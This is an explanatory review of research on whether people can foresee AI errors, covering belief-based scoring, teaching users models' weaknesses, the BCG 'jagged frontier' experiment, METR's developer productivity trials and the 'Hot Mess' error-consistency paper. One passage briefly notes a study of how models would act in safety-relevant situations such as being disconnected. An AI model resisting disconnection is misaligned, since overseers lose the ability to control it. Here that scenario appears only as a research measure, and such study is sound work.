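The stronger model can answer every question that the weaker one can, yet it is less accurate on the questions it receives. It is still the better choice if errors do little harm, but not once an error does more harm than a right answer does good. The loss comes entirely from the user's wrong guess. If the user had tried a few questions in single-variable calculus and then stopped giving the model questions of that kind, the stronger model would have given 200 right answers and no wrong ones.

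Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two imperfect models where one can answer everything the other can, provided the weaker one gets something right. The proof does not say how often it happens. To find out how real models compare, they used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer, and checked those beliefs against the actual answers of eight models. If *b* is the believed probability of success, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each case scores

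*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

The weight α sets how much wrong answers count relative to right ones. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers then divided the total by the highest total possible for that model.

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and was still ahead at 90%. At 99% it scored worst (0.379), while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best (0.392). The researchers conclude that large models can give people false confidence when errors have serious consequences.

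This is weak evidence for a reversal in practice. The gap between best and worst is only 0.013, from a sample of 500 question pairs, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think. When α is 99, the score also barely reflects how many errors a model makes, because it is almost entirely the average doubt people would have had about the wrong answers. A model with a tenth as many errors, each equally surprising, would get about the same score while doing far less damage. The result suggests that people would be no better at foreseeing GPT-4's errors than Alpaca's, but it does not show that they would be worse off using GPT-4.

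### Learning an unfamiliar pattern

People can get used to abilities very unlike their own. Nobody is surprised that a calculator multiplies huge numbers instantly but cannot hold a conversation. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, use this example to distinguish whether a system's limits match what the user expected beforehand from how clearly the user sees those limits. With enough experience, a user can see the limits clearly even if they differ from what the user first expected.

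In their experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. Before seeing each result, they guessed whether the tool would succeed, and earned ten cents for each correct guess. The researchers had planted one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The bidding rules encouraged them to bid what they thought that chance was worth.

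Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, as projection would suggest, and those errors did slightly lower people's expectations of AI in general. They suggest that the bids were similar because both patterns of error were about equally easy to notice. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so the errors were grouped at one end of the sequence, and patterns are rarely so obvious in ordinary use.

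The number of errors did affect bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The success rate fell more steeply, from 90% to 50%, and a proportional drop would have taken bids from 27 cents to 15. Participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted that they would get the success rates they had seen.

Supervisors could also learn a system's weaknesses from someone who has studied its record. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, first asked whether there is anything to teach. They judge a group of similar tasks by two measures:

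coverage = wrong answers in the group / all of the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A group of problems is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the model's errors and the model often fails on it. The researchers set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, or at least one wrong answer in three, and sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one tested. For GPT-3.5, five skills passed the threshold and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one skill passed for the stronger GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2% of its errors.

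So failure patterns exist, but knowing them may not help much. A user who checked every GPT-4o answer in the one group that passed the threshold would still miss almost nine-tenths of the model's errors. Lowering the threshold would include more groups, but the user would then have to read more correct answers for each wrong one.

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether teaching people about a model helps them predict its failures. Twenty people, recruited from doctoral students in language processing and their friends, said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved. Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points among those with a graduate-level background in computer science and by 20 points among the others.

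An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same descriptions and found no benefit, but it measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. A person may realise that the model is probably wrong and still not know the right answer. Realising this is still useful for oversight, because a supervisor can pass the question to someone who does know.

The lessons also made participants worse at predicting failures on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that those descriptions did not clearly cover. A warning about a type of question helps only if the user can recognize questions of that type.

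The study used only 20 questions across 15 categories, so the figure for each category comes from just one or two questions. It also had no comparison group that answered twice without a lesson in between, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions again.

### Evidence that people can foresee errors

Experts who have not been taught about an AI system can sometimes tell which questions it is likely to get wrong. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts in the relevant fields attempted the same questions and rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The figures below include Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate model on the questions with the highest rating.

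| Experts' feasibility rating | Questions | Experts' accuracy | Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (impossible without the experiment) | 65 | 3% | 12% |
| 2 | 135 | 6% | 19% |
| 3 | 49 | 12% | 15% |
| 4 | 107 | 27% | 27% |
| 5 (very feasible) | 49 | 76% | 48% |

Every model did better on the questions rated 5 than on those rated 1. The experts had rated only the questions, so their sense of what was predictable carried over to AI. This is good evidence that people have some idea where AI will fail.

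However, the ratings were a much better guide to the experts' own accuracy than to the model's. The figures in the table imply that a question the experts got right had a higher rating than one they got wrong about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. For Claude Opus 4.5's right and wrong answers, the figure is about 64%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even on the questions rated most feasible, the model was wrong more than half the time.

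Such ratings also take a lot of expert time, because the experts gave them while working through the questions. Some of the pattern may come from the format of the questions. Models were more accurate on multiple-choice questions than on numerical ones, and experts may have rated the multiple-choice ones as more feasible. In that case, a supervisor could get part of the benefit of the ratings just by looking at the format.

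Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found that people and models have trouble with many of the same everyday situations. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios about things like spilled drinks and which way someone is facing. Across 22 groups of questions (11 categories of scenario, each with two question types), people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the model gemma-4-12b preferred the right answer over the wrong one. People who expected this model to struggle where they did would have ranked the groups well by how hard they were for the model.

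The researchers highlighted gemma-4-12b because it was the model that matched people best. It was right only 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right 90% and 87% of the time, but they matched people less closely because they avoided many common human mistakes.

The match was also weaker for individual questions. In one scenario, coffee is on a table and someone turns on the stove. When asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose colder, but fewer than 1% did when the researchers replaced the coffee with stew. Across 96 prompts with similar small changes, the correlation between people and gemma-4-12b was 0.40.

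This study measured whether people and models make the same errors, not whether people can predict a model's errors. People may well expect a model to struggle with a category they find confusing themselves. But someone who is wrongly sure that the stew gets warmer will not expect a model to get that question wrong, and will probably accept the same wrong answer from it.

### Forecasting categories and forecasting items

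These findings are compatible if people can often tell which categories of task a model is bad at, but have much more trouble telling which individual answers will be wrong. Even someone who knew all of those categories could be unable to predict most individual errors.

Suppose a model drafts 100 replies about deliveries and 100 about refunds, and gets 2 of the delivery replies and 20 of the refund replies wrong. A supervisor who knows both error rates can forecast exactly how many replies in each category will be wrong, but can only say that any single refund reply has a 20% chance of being wrong.

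The overall error rate is 11%, so the variance of a single outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) is 0.11 × 0.89, or about 0.098. Each category's error rate is 9 percentage points from the average, so the difference between categories accounts for 0.09², or about 0.008, of that variance. The supervisor's knowledge therefore explains about 8% of the variation between individual replies. The correlation between forecast and outcome is 1 across categories but only about 0.29 across replies.

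Knowing these error rates is still useful. By reading only the refund replies, the supervisor halves the work and sees 20 of the 22 errors. But 80 of the 100 replies read will be fine, and the two errors in the delivery replies will go out unread. If the error rates were 10% and 12%, knowing them would hardly help.

The supervisor also has to choose the right categories, and choosing them by what people find hard does not always work. It would have worked for gemma-4-12b on everyday reasoning, but it would have misled the supervisor on the more varied tasks that Kelly and colleagues tested, where the rank correlation was −0.64. Using a record of the system's own errors is safer.

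With a long enough record, a supervisor could predict individual errors better by dividing the work into narrower categories. Refunds, for example, could be split by currency, then by the customer's country and the age of the order. But each new category needs its own data. To estimate an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, a supervisor would have to check about 750 replies in that category, so a manager who has read twenty replies in total cannot do this for even one.

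## Field experiments on professionals who misjudged where AI would help

Professionals who use AI in their own field have the advantage of already knowing the work. An experienced consultant or programmer can recognise a good answer and knows which parts of a job tend to go wrong. Several experiments have tested how much this knowledge helps by giving people realistic professional tasks to do with and without AI.

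These experiments mostly measure whether AI made the work better or faster, rather than whether it made errors. An expert can save time with a flawed draft that is quick to correct, or lose time with a sound one they could have written faster alone. The results are therefore indirect evidence about whether people can foresee errors. But most people decide whether to hand a task to AI based on how much they expect it to help.

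### The consultants and the jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary of AI ability. Tasks that seem equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides of it, so AI improves the work on one and worsens it on the other, even within the same project. The experiment was run in 2023 with GPT-4, so it doesn't show what AI can do now, but it still shows how skilled people behaved with a tool that was very good at some of their work and bad at the rest.

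The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. They first completed a task without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with an overview of how to write good prompts. Performance counted towards their bonuses, and the top 20% also had their results reported to their supervisors.

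About half of them (385) developed a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas for a neglected market, dividing customers into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could do tasks like these well from simple prompts, so the tasks were inside the frontier.

The other 373 consultants advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when it had the instructions, the data and the interviews, so this task lay outside the frontier.

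| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks (inside)** | | | |
| Share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case (outside)** | | | |
| Correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

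Averaged over the two AI conditions, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the shoe tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. On the brand case, around 35% of their recommendations were wrong, compared with 16% among consultants who worked without GPT-4.

The prompting overview used videos and documents to show effective ways to use the tool. It raised quality a little further on the shoe tasks. On the brand case, the consultants who received it did worst of all, although the gap between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level and may be due to chance. If the gap is real, the overview may have taught people how to get more out of GPT-4 but not when to distrust it. The lessons that Stringham and colleagues gave, by contrast, described the model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

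AI also made the wrong recommendations more convincing. Graders who did not know the right answer scored how clear, persuasive and coherent each argument was. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored about 7 out of 10 after statistical adjustment, while correct ones written without it averaged 6. A partner who judged the work by how well it read would therefore have tended to prefer the wrong advice.

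### What the consultant experiment leaves open

The brand case shows that access to AI can make skilled people do worse on familiar work. It cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers revised and retested the case several times until people did well at it and GPT-4 struggled. A single case also cannot show what share of a consultant's work lies outside the frontier.

The experiment also does not measure how well consultants can tell which side of the frontier a task is on. Each consultant worked on either the shoe tasks or the brand case, so none had to choose between them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not ask consultants to predict whether AI would help with the case. They inferred from the drop in performance that consultants relied on it too much. The inference is reasonable, since consultants could have ignored GPT-4 and their bonuses did not depend on speed, yet those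 with AI finished sooner and with worse results. But the firm had encouraged them to use GPT-4, and some may have followed its advice despite doubting it.

*Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) offers some evidence that the pattern extends beyond tasks chosen to defeat a model. In the study, 128 knowledge workers at a multinational industrial company did three tasks meant to represent their ordinary work: acquiring knowledge, packaging it for others and creating something new. Those with AI were faster on all three. Quality improved for packaging and creation but fell for acquisition, where it also varied more from person to person. Workers can see the time saved but often not the loss of quality, so someone who judged AI by speed alone would have concluded that it helped with all three tasks.

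### Two ways to misjudge the benefit

A forecast of how much AI will help can be wrong about the average benefit or about which tasks benefit. Suppose two programmers, Ana and Ben, forecast how many minutes AI will save them on each of the same four tasks.

| Task | Minutes AI really saves | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests | 40 | 70 | −50 |
| Update the documentation | 10 | 40 | −20 |
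| Fix a display fault | −20 | 10 | 10 |
| Reorganise old code | −50 | −20 | 40 |
| Average | −5 | 25 | −5 |

Ana overestimates the time AI will save by 30 minutes on every task, but she ranks the tasks correctly. Ben's estimates are right on average, but he ranks the tasks in reverse order. If each uses AI wherever they expect it to save time, Ana uses it on the first three tasks and saves 30 minutes in total, while Ben uses it on the last two and loses 70 minutes.

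Let *f* be the forecast for a task and *g* the real saving. The average squared error of the forecasts splits into two parts:

mean of (*f* − *g*)² = (mean of *f* − mean of *g*)² + variance of (*f* − *g*)

Ana's error of 900 comes entirely from the first part, and Ben's error of 4,500 entirely from the second. Ana's is much easier to fix. Once she learns that she is 30 minutes too optimistic, she can subtract 30 from each forecast, use AI only for the tests and the documentation, and save the full 50 minutes available. Ben can't correct his forecasts this way because his average is already right.

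It is hard to tell which kind of mistake people are making. A programmer normally does a task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody observes *g* for a single task. Researchers can estimate the average of *g* by randomly choosing which tasks people may use AI for. They have to compare the measured benefit on tasks where people forecast a large benefit with that on tasks where they forecast a small one to learn whether people know which tasks benefit.

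### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that asked developers directly for forecasts. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own open-source programs for an average of five years. The programs averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task, with even odds.

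The trial covered 246 tasks averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude models from early 2025.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers beforehand | −24% |
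| Estimate by the developers afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it and later believed they had needed 80, but the measured effect implies 119. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. It is much more certain that the developers overestimated how much AI would help, because even if the true slowdown were only 2%, their forecast would have been off by 26 percentage points.

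Using AI for weeks barely changed the developers' minds. One possible reason is that a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without AI, and software tasks vary too much in length for casual comparison. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found signs of the same misjudgement outside professional work, with people overestimating the benefits of AI on simple tasks. AI reduced mental effort on 17 of 24 tasks but slowed people down on five, including naming the colour made by mixing white and black.

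The developers in the trial clearly misjudged the average benefit of AI, but it is less clear whether they also misjudged which tasks would benefit. Their time forecasts correlated fairly well with actual times, at 0.64 on tasks where they could use AI and 0.59 on the others. But this means they knew which tasks were long. Someone who knows that a redesign takes longer than a spelling correction will score well on this measure without knowing anything about where AI helps.

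Too much optimism about every task is enough to produce a slowdown, even when developers are free to leave AI off whenever it would slow them down. The slowdown therefore doesn't prove that they misjudged which tasks AI would help with most. If Ana had been 60 minutes too optimistic instead of 30, she would have used AI on all four tasks and lost 20 minutes, even though she still ranked them in the right order. Some developers also said that being in an experiment led them to use AI more than was productive.

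Familiarity with a task was at least one sign the developers could have used to judge whether AI would help. Before starting, they rated their familiarity with each kind of task, and AI slowed them down more on the familiar ones. Several remarked on this. One said AI had saved three hours on a first attempt with an unfamiliar tool, and another said it could not match the dedicated maintainer of a specialised piece of code. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence because they collected the ratings for only the second half of the tasks.

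They also warn against applying the slowdown to other settings. The developers knew their programs exceptionally well, and the programs were old, large and full of unwritten conventions that AI tools had no information about. Programmers starting something new or working on unfamiliar code may well have saved time, even with early 2025 tools.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can carry out programming tasks on their own. The trial included 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026. When AI was allowed, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no difference.

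METR does not consider these figures reliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them twenty. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin toss had ruled out AI. Task times also became hard to record because people often worked on something else while an agent was running.

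METR thinks that the missing tasks and developers make the measured benefit too small, and that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this partly on conversations with participants and describes its data as very weak evidence about the size of the change.

The argument about missing tasks depends on whether developers know which tasks benefit most from AI. If they hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to help most, and they are right, the benefit measured on the remaining tasks will be too small. If their expectations are no better than guesses, the held-back tasks will benefit about as much as the rest, and leaving them out will not bias the result. METR's view that its estimate is too low therefore assumes that developers have some ability to predict which tasks AI will help more, even though they badly misjudged its average effect in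 2025.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the published data to compare the time AI saved with the time developers had expected it to save. Across the whole sample, tasks took about 6% less time when AI was allowed. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developers' forecasts therefore seem to have carried some information about where AI would help.

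The evidence is thin. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, and higher thresholds tended to produce larger differences. A first attempt using the raw forecasts gave odd results. TFD reports no margin of error for the gap between 12% and 5%.

Another weakness of the threshold is that AI can save an hour only on a long task. A developer who expects AI to cut every task by a quarter will forecast a saving of one hour on a four-hour task and 15 minutes on a one-hour task, even with no idea which kinds of work suit AI. If AI saves a larger proportion of the time on long tasks, this developer will seem to have predicted where AI helps. A better test would compare the forecast percentage saving with the measured one among tasks of similar length.

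Even on tasks where developers forecast large savings, the benefit was probably smaller than they expected. A 12% saving amounts to an hour only on tasks that take at least 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. The results are consistent with developers being too optimistic overall and having a weak sense of which tasks benefit.

Later self-reports are higher, but nobody knows how much to discount them. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more value they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of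 any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two measures. It could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Estimates based on actual use also vary widely. METR (2026) analyzed logs from seven technical staff who used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that tasks done with the agent would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit, partly because people choose which tasks to give the agent.

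### Law students' judgements after the fact

In two experiments in law, researchers asked participants after they had finished their tasks where AI had helped. Judging this afterwards is easier than predicting it, but people need to be able to do it to learn from experience. In the summer of 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had law students complete four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. Each student used GPT-4 for two of them, after about two hours of training videos.

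| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | +0.24 | −32% |
| Complaint to a court | +0.17 | −24% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21% |
| Memo to a client | −0.07 | −12% |

GPT-4 produced a statistically significant improvement in grades only on the contract, but it saved the students time on every task. In an anonymous survey taken before they knew their grades, the students correctly identified the tasks on which GPT-4 had helped most. They may have inferred this from the time they saved, because the tasks with the largest gains in quality also had the largest savings in time. No student used GPT-4 on all four tasks, so the survey's ranking of the tasks combines the impressions of two groups.

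In a later, less encouraging trial, law students could see that AI had helped them but were less accurate about which tool had helped in which way. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, compared two tools that are now old, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources. Students with these tools were substantially more productive on five of six tasks. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, they thought o1-preview was better for speed and Vincent AI for quality, which differed somewhat from the measured results.

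Similar kinds of AI help can have very different effects. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints to work on, some with AI-written summaries and some with passages highlighted by AI. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries made no difference. A law firm that knew only that AI helps with complaints could easily buy the wrong feature.

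### Skill as a clue to where AI helps

In several of these experiments, AI seemed to help people most with work they do badly on their own. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants who had scored in the lower half on the first task gained more on the shoe tasks, and Choi and colleagues found that weaker students gained most on the contract and the complaint. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026), 673 German IT apprentices did better with AI on every type of task, and the gains tended to be larger where apprentices without AI did worst. On tasks beyond their training, AI raised their productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points.

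This may also explain why a task that AI cannot do alone is sometimes still worth giving to a person with AI. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 BCG consultants data science tasks that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Consultants who had ChatGPT and some training in using it did better than the others on three tasks. On the brand case, however, most consultants would have been right without help, so following bad advice could do more harm.

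Asking "How well would I do this alone?" is a practical way for professionals to decide where to use AI because they can do it before seeing any output, but it doesn't work everywhere. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a sales experiment with 40 agents and 3,144 customers in which skilled agents benefited more. A chatbot screened out uninterested customers and passed on the rest, so less skilled agents got harder cases and became slower.

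The rule is also little help in predicting which outputs will be wrong. People who follow it use AI on the work they know least about, where they are likely to have the most trouble recognising errors. The consultants in the data science experiment did better with ChatGPT than without it but did not match expert data scientists, so their employer would still have needed an expert to find what they had missed.

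## Whether larger models and reasoning training make errors harder to foresee

A supervisor who has learned where an AI system makes errors may have to relearn this when the developer replaces it with a larger model, or with one trained to reason step by step before answering. The new model will usually make fewer errors, but the supervisor may not be able to foresee the ones that remain.

Errors can become rarer without otherwise changing. They can also become less patterned, so that the topic or format of a task is less useful for predicting whether the model will get it wrong. And they can become harder for people to anticipate. People can anticipate errors only if the errors follow a pattern and they know what it is. Most of the research is about how rare or how patterned errors are, and very little tests whether people can anticipate them.

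### Consistent and inconsistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models fail in the same way each time they attempt a task. The researchers wanted to know whether very capable AI would do harm by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The answer also matters for oversight, because if failures are random, nobody can forecast which run will go wrong.

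The researchers ran each model on the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

The calculation is simplest for tasks that a model either passes or fails, such as writing code that is checked by automatic tests. If a model passes with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A has a 90% chance of getting each question right. Model B always gets the same 900 right and the other 100 wrong.

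| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average squared bias | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Average variance | 0.09 | 0 |
| Error-incoherence | 90% | 0% |

With pass-or-fail scoring, error-incoherence is also the chance that a model would pass a failed task on a second run. If model A gets a question wrong, it will probably get it right next time, whereas model B will keep getting it wrong.

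### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems from real software, and questions about how a model would act in situations relevant to safety, such as being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

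Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning and, in programming, with the number of actions it took. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, though accuracy was about the same. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this may have nothing to do with the models, because a long chain of reasoning might be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one.

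The length of a model's reasoning is somewhat useful as a warning sign when comparing questions, since models were less accurate on questions that took longer reasoning. It is much less useful for judging a single answer, because long and short attempts at the same question were about equally likely to be right.

To study the effect of size, the researchers grouped general-knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call that second trend noisy. Larger Gemma 3 models from Google also made less consistent errors on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models from Meta did not.

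Letting models reason for longer improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling rather than the cause of its inconsistent errors.

Averaging several attempts had a clearer effect. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, up to 32, and bias did not change. If a model has a variance of 0.09 and a squared bias of 0.01, averaging nine attempts cuts the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 90% to 50%. Averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent cannot undo a sent email or a deleted file and try again.

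### Criticism of the measure

RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. With Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also found the word "incoherence" misleading, since a model that almost never errs can still score high on incoherence if its few errors are random.

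In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They revised their blog post to clarify that the measure concerns what errors consist of, not how many there are. They said the effect of model size was complex but called the link with task length "extremely robust".

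The team also replied that error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of their three kinds of experiment on size. One of the two used tiny models trained to imitate a mathematical procedure, and the other was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence. Neither measures how language models' errors change with size.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more basic problem. On multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence counts nearly all of the error as variance whenever the model's most common answer is right. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum score of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. Error-incoherence can therefore rise as accuracy improves, even if the model changes its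 answers less often. The same is true of the pass-or-fail version, in which a model with the same chance of success on every task has an error-incoherence equal to its success rate.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of inconsistency to the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. In all three model families, the largest model was more consistent than the smallest on every measure. One measure was how often a model gets wrong a question it usually gets right. Such errors would surprise someone who had seen the model succeed, and larger models made fewer of them.

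The amount of variance also matters more to a forecaster than its share of the error. With pass-or-fail scoring, the average variance equals the Brier score of the best possible forecast. If a company replaces a model that has a 10% error rate and 50% error-incoherence with one that has a 2% error rate and 90% error-incoherence, the variance falls from 0.05 to 0.018. Chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors, but the user faces less unavoidable uncertainty.

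### More reasoning on easy tasks

More recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, in which Kelly and colleagues ran the same models with different amounts of reasoning. The benefit of more reasoning depended heavily on the type of task. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its chance of getting all 16 attempts in a family right from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

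Extra reasoning concentrated this model's errors in the vision tasks. A user would have had good reason to check both vision and symbolic tasks at low effort, but at high effort most of the benefit would have come from checking the vision tasks. But people found the vision tasks easier than the symbolic ones, so users who relied on their own sense of difficulty would have focused on the symbolic tasks instead. More reasoning therefore made the errors easier to foresee for someone with the model's test results, and possibly harder for someone without them.

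The published figures also show whether extra reasoning removes errors that vary between attempts or errors that persist. Each cell in this table shows the change from low reasoning effort to the highest effort tested. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the chance that a model that has just failed a prompt would also fail it on the next three attempts.

| Model | Fails one attempt | Fails all of four attempts | After one failure, fails three more |
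|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5.1% → 2.2% | 2.1% → 2.1% | 41% → 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 6.9% → 2.7% | 3.2% → 1.6% | 46% → 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 9.1% → 4.4% | 4.4% → 3.0% | 48% → 68% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.1% → 3.2% | 2.4% → 2.1% | 77% → 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9.0% → 6.6% | 6.3% → 4.7% | 70% → 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20.7% → 8.3% | 13.6% → 5.5% | 66% → 66% |

Extra reasoning removed nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors that came and went between attempts but left the persistent ones. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon changed in the same direction. In the two Claude models, both kinds of error fell by about the same proportion. Gemini 4 Neon hardly changed. It was the only model whose remaining errors became less persistent, but its differences are small enough to be chance.

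This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that larger models' errors became more consistent on easy questions. The exam has no hard questions on which to test the opposite trend. Both studies varied how long models reasoned, but neither compared the consistency of a model's errors before and after reasoning training, so they are only indirect evidence about its effects.

### Catching errors by running the model again

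Inconsistent errors are hard to forecast, but they are often easy to catch. Suppose a supervisor runs models A and B three times on each of the 1,000 questions, and reads the first answer whenever the three answers disagree. Model A's first answer is wrong on 100 questions, and on 99 of them at least one later answer differs. Its answers also disagree on 171 of the 900 questions it got right the first time, so the supervisor reads 270 answers, including 99 of the 100 wrong ones. Model B gives the same answer to a question every time, so the supervisor reads none of its answers and misses all 100 errors.

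Model A is less predictable before the run than the other model, but it is much easier to supervise. If the supervisor accepted the majority answer from three runs, model A's errors would fall from 100 to about 28 without anyone reading the answers. The extra computing usually costs less than a person's time. An increase in error-incoherence could therefore help a supervisor who can afford to repeat the work.

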